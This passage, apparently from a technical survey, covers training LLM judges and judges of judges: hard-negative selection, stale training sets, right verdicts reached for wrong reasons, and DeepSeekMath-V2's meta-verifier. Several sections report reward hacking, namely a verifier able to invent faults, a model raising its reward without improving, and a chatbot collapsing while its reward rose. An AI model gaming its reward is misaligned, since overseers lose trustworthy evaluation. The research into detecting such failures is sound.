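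*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also supports wider gaps, again for models that write answers. On hard questions, a model rated its own attempts, and the researchers paired its highest-rated correct answer with its lowest-rated wrong one. After DPO training on these pairs, success on a single attempt was 5.4% higher than after training on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong answers. The margin between right and wrong answers kept growing with both kinds of pair, but with the random pairs, performance stopped improving about halfway through training, so a growing margin is poor evidence that a model is still learning something useful.

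The closest result for judges is from Trivedi and colleagues, who compared different minimum gaps between the good and the bad judgment. A wider minimum gap also worked better there, though perhaps because it removed some wrong labels.

These results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that small-margin pairs improved reward models on Chat-Hard. Qi and colleagues measured a model's margin, which shows how hard a pair is for that model, whereas the gap between ratings shows how different the raters thought the answers were. If one answer is plainly wrong but a model scores it about as high as the better answer, or higher, the pair has a wide gap in ratings and a small or negative margin. Such pairs are probably the most useful hard negatives, because their labels are reliable and the model can still learn from them.

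### Ways to choose the difficulty

Developers also use pass-rate filters, like the ones described earlier for judges, when they train models to answer questions. *Vela* (2026) samples four responses to each task and keeps the task if their average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) keeps problems that the model solves at least once but in no more than 80% of attempts, and lowers the upper limit to 40% when harder problems are needed.

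Both projects measure how hard a task is to answer. This is only a rough guide to how hard the answers are to judge, because a hard problem can have wrong solutions that are easy to spot. For example, a solution to a difficult geometry problem might end with a negative length.

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) consider both kinds of difficulty. They collect 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, eight from each of two models, and prefer problems with both right and wrong solutions. They expect the wrong solutions to these problems to be nearly correct. For each problem, they keep equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. They then train the judge with a form of GRPO, dropping any group in which its verdicts are all right or all wrong. This second filter, like RightDiff's, depends on the judge's performance.

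This training was meant to improve the model's answers. After practising as a judge, the same model trained on solving problems and averaged 79.8% on five mathematics tests. A model that spent the same number of training steps only on solving problems averaged 76.1%, and its answers were much longer. These results are little evidence of the filter's effect, because the paper's two further experiments change the order and combination of judging and solving but not the difficulty of the problems.

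Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately include negatives of varying difficulty in *One Model to Critique Them All*. Their judge, ToolRM, compares two attempts by an AI agent to call a software tool, such as a flight search. Five models attempt each task, and a program scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a known correct call. If the correct call has four settings and an attempt gets three right, it scores 0.75.

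The researchers drop a task if all of the attempts are perfect, because there is nothing to compare. They also drop it if none is perfect, because they suspect a mistake in the task or in the supposedly correct call. The second rule also protects against wrong labels, though it must also remove some tasks that are merely difficult. The researchers then pair the remaining attempts and select 30,000 pairs, balancing small and large differences in score and preferring complicated tasks. The trained judges were up to 14% more accurate at comparing attempts than the models they started from. That figure reflects the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the mixture of easy and hard pairs contributed.

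An early version of ToolRM learned to score attempts one at a time. It picked up the typical distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on new kinds of task, so the researchers switched to comparing attempts. Changing how hard the negatives are won't fix a training task that a judge can do well on without examining the answer.

A developer can also set the difficulty while creating the pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt et al., 2026) does this for two medical tasks. In one, the answer lists the key elements of a clinical trial, such as the patients and the treatment, and a program adds or deletes items. In the other, the answer is a clinical calculation, and the program alters the numbers that go into it. The program then ranks the answers by how close they are to the correct one. Pairs from neighbouring ranks are hard, and pairs from distant ranks are easy.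 The researchers divide the pairs into three equal bands of difficulty and drop pairs whose two answers have almost the same score.

The best judge trained by de Oliveira and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 69% of the hard pairs, 83% of the medium ones and 90% of the easy ones. So the pairs meant to be harder were harder for the judge, which isn't guaranteed when a language model writes the negatives. The GRPO stage of training used five judgments per pair, and a pair gives no usable signal when all five are right. If all the pairs in a band were equally difficult, a judge this accurate would get all five right for about 59% of the easy pairs and 16% of the hard ones, so the hard pairs would provide a usable signal much more often. The study used all three bands in training and did not compare mixtures, so its results don't show which mixture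 would be best.

Benchmark scores may not show how hard the negatives should be either. Li and colleagues divided their edited captions by whether CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text, could detect the edit, which is one way to separate easy negatives from hard ones. They trained a reward model on each half. The two models got similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in how well they recognised invented details in captions. Developers therefore need to test a mixture of easy and hard negatives on the mistakes they want the judge to catch.

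### Why a fixed set goes out of date

Hard pairs become easier as a judge improves. When the judge gets a pair right half the time, more than 99% of groups of eight verdicts on that pair include both right and wrong ones. Once its accuracy on the pair reaches 95%, only about a third of groups do.

A developer can drop the other groups during GRPO training, but only after the judge has written the judgments in them. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* avoids this wasted computation by filtering its problems in advance. However, an advance filter becomes less accurate as the model improves, so a developer who relies on one should repeat it from time to time. For models that recognise similar images, *LoOp* (2021) describes earlier methods that go further by creating new negatives during training. Some of these methods also control how hard the negatives are.

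Finding new hard negatives brings back the problem of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues note that as a retriever gets better, the documents it ranks highest are more likely to be relevant ones that nobody has labelled. The same should be true of a judge. Once it rejects nearly all the truly bad examples, many of the "negatives" it still accepts will be acceptable, so each round of selection needs a stricter check for wrong labels than the last.

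A training set also becomes outdated as the models that write the answers improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, whose models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and a mostly newer, stronger group, whose models solved 42% to 50%. They paired right and wrong solutions from the same model, then trained judges on pairs from one group and tested them on pairs from both. They used three starting models and three training methods for the judges.

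The table gives the range across the three starting models, in percentage points. A judge got credit for a pair only if it was right in both orders.

| Training method | Judge trained on older answers: change when the answers are newer | Gain on newer answers from training on newer answers instead | Effect of that switch on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −4.1 to −0.9 | +0.3 to +2.0 | −3.3 to −1.6 |
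| DPO | −5.5 to −1.6 | +4.3 to +7.0 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Both | −6.2 to −3.2 | +4.0 to +7.6 | −2.9 to +2.1 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. This decline seems to come mainly from the mismatch between the training data and the test, not from newer answers being harder to judge. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on newer answers than on older ones.

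New data helped much more when training included DPO. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO uses negatives, so up-to-date negatives may be especially valuable. This explanation is tentative because the two methods also differ in other ways, and the experiment replaced the answers and the judgments together.

A developer can sometimes update an old judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. Before the further training, these judges were 4.3 to 7.0 points behind judges trained only on newer answers. Afterward, the gap shrank to 3.3 points for one starting model and to less than 1 point for the other two.

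In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. Updating the answers while keeping the same questions would therefore solve only part of the problem. All the models in this study are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current judges.

The training data for a judge of judges can go out of date when the models that write the answers change or when the models that judge those answers change. Liu and colleagues reduced the second risk by training their meta RM partly on judgments from the judge it would later check.

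Li and colleagues tried something similar with captions. They had the captioning models they wanted to improve write 16 captions for each picture, used automatic checks to find the faulty ones, and retrained their reward model on these real mistakes. Using the retrained model to pick the best of the 16 reduced hallucination, a measure based on how often a caption mentions objects that aren't in the picture, by 5.1 points compared with the models' ordinary captions. But the retrained reward model scored lower than the original on every reward benchmark, so a developer choosing by benchmark score would have kept the original.

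## Can a judge of judges detect a right verdict reached for a wrong reason?

A judgment can be bad even when it picks the right answer. In the February 2028 example, one judgment correctly picks A but argues that every even-numbered year is a leap year. A judge of judges can't detect this error from the verdict, so it has to test the reason.

A right verdict reached for a wrong reason is the hard negative specific to judging judgments. Most published pairs of judgments don't require a model to detect it, because the two verdicts usually differ, as in Con-J and in most pairs from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

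### How often judges are right for the wrong reason

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured this failure in judges of answers. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A offers sympathy and a few suggestions, while answer B explains the biology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly prefers A, but only because its bullet points are easy to scan. The reference reason is that A responds to the user's feelings. Lai and colleagues call this "spurious correctness" and calculate its rate as

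spurious correctness = (right verdicts whose reasoning misses the reference reason) ÷ (all right verdicts)

The table shows selected results on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking version | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking version | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
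| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges' accuracy differs by less than 6 points, but their rates of spurious correctness differ about tenfold. Gemini 3 Pro's low rate should be treated with some caution, because the same model wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the other judges' reasons matched them. A judge may also have a valid reason that the reference lacks. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that strong models' low rates make it a minor problem. Those rates could also be low because strong models tend to give the same reasons as Gemini.

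The difference affected training. Lai and colleagues trained two copies of a chatbot, one with RRM-32B and one with Qwen3-14B, which are almost equally accurate. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the other copy's performance collapsed even as its reward rose.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written by people as its reference. In one case, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. The human annotator gave four reasons: answer A never names the app, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and answer B omits the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both correctly preferred B. o3 gave three of the four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and praised B for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters.

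Even the best judges in that study recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. A judge can give one sound reason and leave out three others, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the judges' reasoning was wrong.

### A verifier that could invent faults

DeepSeekMath-V2 includes a trained judge of judges meant to catch wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues first trained a "verifier", a judge of answers that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs.

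At first, the verifier's reward was

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the expert's score, and format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The list of faults doesn't affect this reward, so the verifier could invent faults.

Experts therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses as well. An analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it lists hold up and 0.5 if only some do. If they all hold up, it gets 1, unless it misdescribes something or its score doesn't follow from the faults, in which case it gets 0.5. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

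reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × grade

The next table applies both rules to a proof that the experts scored 0, assuming the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults listed by the verifier | Verifier's score | Old reward | Grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fatal error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
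| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The grade of 1 in the last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to check only the faults that an analysis lists and to accept an analysis that lists none, even when the proof has obvious errors. The verifier loses reward for a missed fault only if it also gets the score wrong. If a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that finds one of them and scores the proof 0 still receives the full reward.

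The average grade of the verifier's analyses on validation proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The new reward therefore seems to have removed many invented faults.

However, those grades came from the meta-verifier, whose grades were also part of the reward. Training can raise a reward without improving the underlying quality, as it did in one version of *RecurSE*. The DeepSeekMath-V2 meta-verifier learned from expert grades, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

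The independent checks are less direct. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human scoring of proofs with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis lists faults, the meta-verification step runs several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these runs confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
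4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or drops out of the data.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures. Experts also graded the finished system's proofs, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These are strong results for the system as a whole, but Shao and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained without the meta-verifier. A more direct test would have experts grade analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

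### What verdict-only scores hide

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests judges of answers, uses expert analyses to check the judges' reasoning. It contains 888 proofs written by language models, mostly on university-level mathematics. Experts separated fatal errors from small, easily fixed slips. They read each proof to the end, because a harmless slip can come before the error that invalidates the proof.

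Each model under test decides whether a proof is valid and explains why. One set of scores counts only the verdicts. For the other set, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, acts as the judge of judges and checks whether the explanation also matches the experts' analysis. Both sets use the same three measures:

true positive rate = (valid proofs accepted) ÷ (all valid proofs)

true negative rate = (invalid proofs rejected) ÷ (all invalid proofs)

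balanced F1 = 2 × (true positive rate × true negative rate) ÷ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

The table shows selected results in percent. The true positive rates are for verdicts only.

| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate: verdict only | With reasons | Balanced F1: verdict only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
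| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.1 was the best balanced F1 with reasons among the eleven models and settings tested. Stronger models have appeared since.

Checking the reasons lowered the average true negative rate by 12.3 points, from about 57% to 45%, so about one in five correct rejections came with an explanation that didn't match the experts'. The share was one in four for GPT-5.5 and about one in thirteen for Claude Opus 4.8, perhaps because Claude rejected few proofs and those had more obvious errors. The true positive rates hardly changed, since a valid proof has no serious error for a judge to misidentify.

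A judge with a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate accepts too much. A judge that approved every proof would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Gpt-oss-120b accepted 95% of the valid proofs but also 61% of the invalid ones. If only 100 of 1,000 proofs were valid, it would accept about 95 valid proofs and 552 invalid ones, so only 15% of the proofs it approved would be valid. If a developer used it as a reward model, training would often reward proofs that merely look right.

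A stricter judge can also reject valid reasoning. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A strict judge would probably make the same mistake with the February judgment that leaves out "2028 is a leap year."

These figures don't describe all proof checking, because the researchers deliberately chose proofs on which another model's verdicts varied, so the invalid ones tend to look plausible. In *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open research problems, a verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few accepted proofs, the true error rate among them could still be as high as about 16%, and the result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

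### Comparing reasons with a reference

Gpt-oss-120b had one of the lowest scores as a judge of proofs, but it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time as a judge of judges. It could do this because it had the experts' analysis to compare with, and deciding whether two explanations describe the same error requires much less mathematics than finding the error.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* provides similar evidence outside mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether judges with the right verdict had named the planted error. On a sample of 120 explanations, it agreed with a human annotator 91.7% of the time. The published error rates imply that the annotator rejected 42 explanations and that Claude rejected all of them too. Claude's only mistakes were to reject ten acceptable explanations, mostly about omissions. The annotator could see Claude's labels, which may have inflated the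 agreement.

Even without special training, existing models can detect most wrong reasons when they have a reference to compare against. Several projects use this ability to train better judges of answers.

Wang and colleagues' MetaJudge method uses a language model to match a judge's reasons with reasons given by humans. Each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason, so a vague remark can't get credit for several specific points. After training only on verdicts, a judge recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25% before training. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share rose to 37%.

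For the verdict-only judge, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons brought this share below 0.1%. Rewarding reasons alone didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

Lai and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone. The model became slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3, but its rate of spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded a right verdict only if its reasoning matched the reference, the rate fell to 29.2%.

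### Training on the right differences

*RightDiff*, by Chen and colleagues, extends this approach. Its judge first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion, and gives a verdict.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, writes the training examples in separate steps. It writes the criteria from the request and the list of differences, without access to the answers, so that it can't invent criteria to defend an answer it already prefers. The researchers discard an example if the verdict is wrong or if a quotation doesn't appear in the answers. The material differences and criteria in the remaining examples become the reference evidence.

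The judge first learns from 50,000 of these examples by supervised fine-tuning. GRPO follows, with 5,000 pairs that passed the two-to-six filter described earlier. For each judgment, a MetaJudge compares the judge's claims with the K items of reference evidence and scores each match from 0 to 1. It also checks that the claims are true of the two answers. The reward is

reward = (sum of the match scores) ÷ K if the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise

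Suppose there are four reference items and the judge makes six claims. Only the first four claims count, so the judge can't raise its score by listing more. If their match scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the reward is 2.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.56. A judge that reaches the right verdict using only irrelevant differences gets 0. Eight right verdicts can therefore receive different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal it would not get from rewarding the verdict alone.

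The filter measures how hard the verdict is, not how hard the reasoning is, so it discards a pair if all eight verdicts are right, even if all eight reasons are wrong. Such pairs contain the failure that the reward is meant to correct. Chen and colleagues didn't compare this filter with others.

They did test changes to the reward, using an 8-billion-parameter judge:

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without matching evidence | Differences listed per pair |
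|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Rewards added instead of multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the share of right verdicts that lacked matching evidence. It raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the more polished one. Adding the two rewards worked less well than multiplying them, because the judge still received some reward for plausible reasons when its verdict was wrong. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed more than twice as many differences.

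The full method's 5.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training directly rewarded matching evidence. Accuracy on RM-Bench is a better test, since its labels don't depend on the MetaJudge. The full method beat verdict-only training by 4.3 points on RM-Bench, compared with 0.7 points on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on JudgeBench, where their larger judge scored 75.7% when they rewarded only its verdicts and 82.0% when they also rewarded its reasons.

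*AdvancedMathBench* reports a smaller gain for judges of proofs. Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict raised balanced F1 on verdicts from 66.4 to 69.0. The test had only 94 proofs, so this difference could be due to chance.

### When both models make the same mistake

A judge of judges can't reliably reject a false reason if it would make the same mistake. If it also treats every even-numbered year as a leap year, it won't find the error in the judgment about February 2028.

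Suppose 20% of a judge's right verdicts have wrong reasons, and the judge of judges misses 10% of wrong reasons. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the judge of judges will accept a wrong reason for 2% of the right verdicts. If it instead shares the false belief behind half of the wrong reasons and accepts all of those, while still missing 10% of the rest, the figure rises to 11%. A test using mistakes from unrelated models could miss this increase.

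Running the same model several times and taking a majority vote, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, reduces random mistakes but not those the model makes consistently. Its improved verifier also learned both to analyse proofs and to assess such analyses. In *RightDiff*, the trained judge, the MetaJudge and the model that wrote the reference evidence all belong to the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues also tested their judge against evidence based on human preferences, but another Qwen model wrote out that evidence.

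Silva and colleagues list shared biases among the main unsolved problems of meta-judging. They cite a study in which judges of judges were about as consistent as single judges under bias tests, with a modest improvement in position bias.

Some results are more reassuring. Wang and colleagues ran their matching step with two models from different companies, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, and got almost identical scores for the judges under test. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* repeated its check of 120 explanations with GPT-4o and found no sign that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had favoured explanations by other Claude models. But in both cases the checkers had a reference, so their beliefs about the question mattered less.

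Shao and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. A judge looking for an error in a 40-step proof may have to examine every step, while a judge of judges can concentrate on the step the analysis names. A single counterexample, such as 2026, refutes the rule about even-numbered years. Shao and colleagues also say models need fewer examples to learn this task, although they give no measurements.

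This reply is convincing for careless mistakes, such as an invented error or a misquoted step. A model that makes one while reading a whole proof may well notice it when looking at a single step. But the VerifierBench results suggest that avoiding an error and noticing it in someone else's work are partly separate skills. GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but accepted 74 invalid proofs that contained such errors.

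The reply is weaker for false beliefs, because pointing to a false claim doesn't help a model that accepts it as true. It also doesn't cover faults that the first judge missed. To find those, the judge of judges would have to search the whole proof itself, and DeepSeekMath-V2 instructs it not to. Better problem-solving may help. On 31 doctoral-level problems in *AdvancedMathBench*, models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones for the right reason, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

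Researchers could measure the effect of shared errors by asking the judge of judges to answer the original questions. They could then compare how often it detects a false reason when its own answer contains the same mistake and when it doesn't. Neither DeepSeekMath-V2 nor *RightDiff* includes this comparison.
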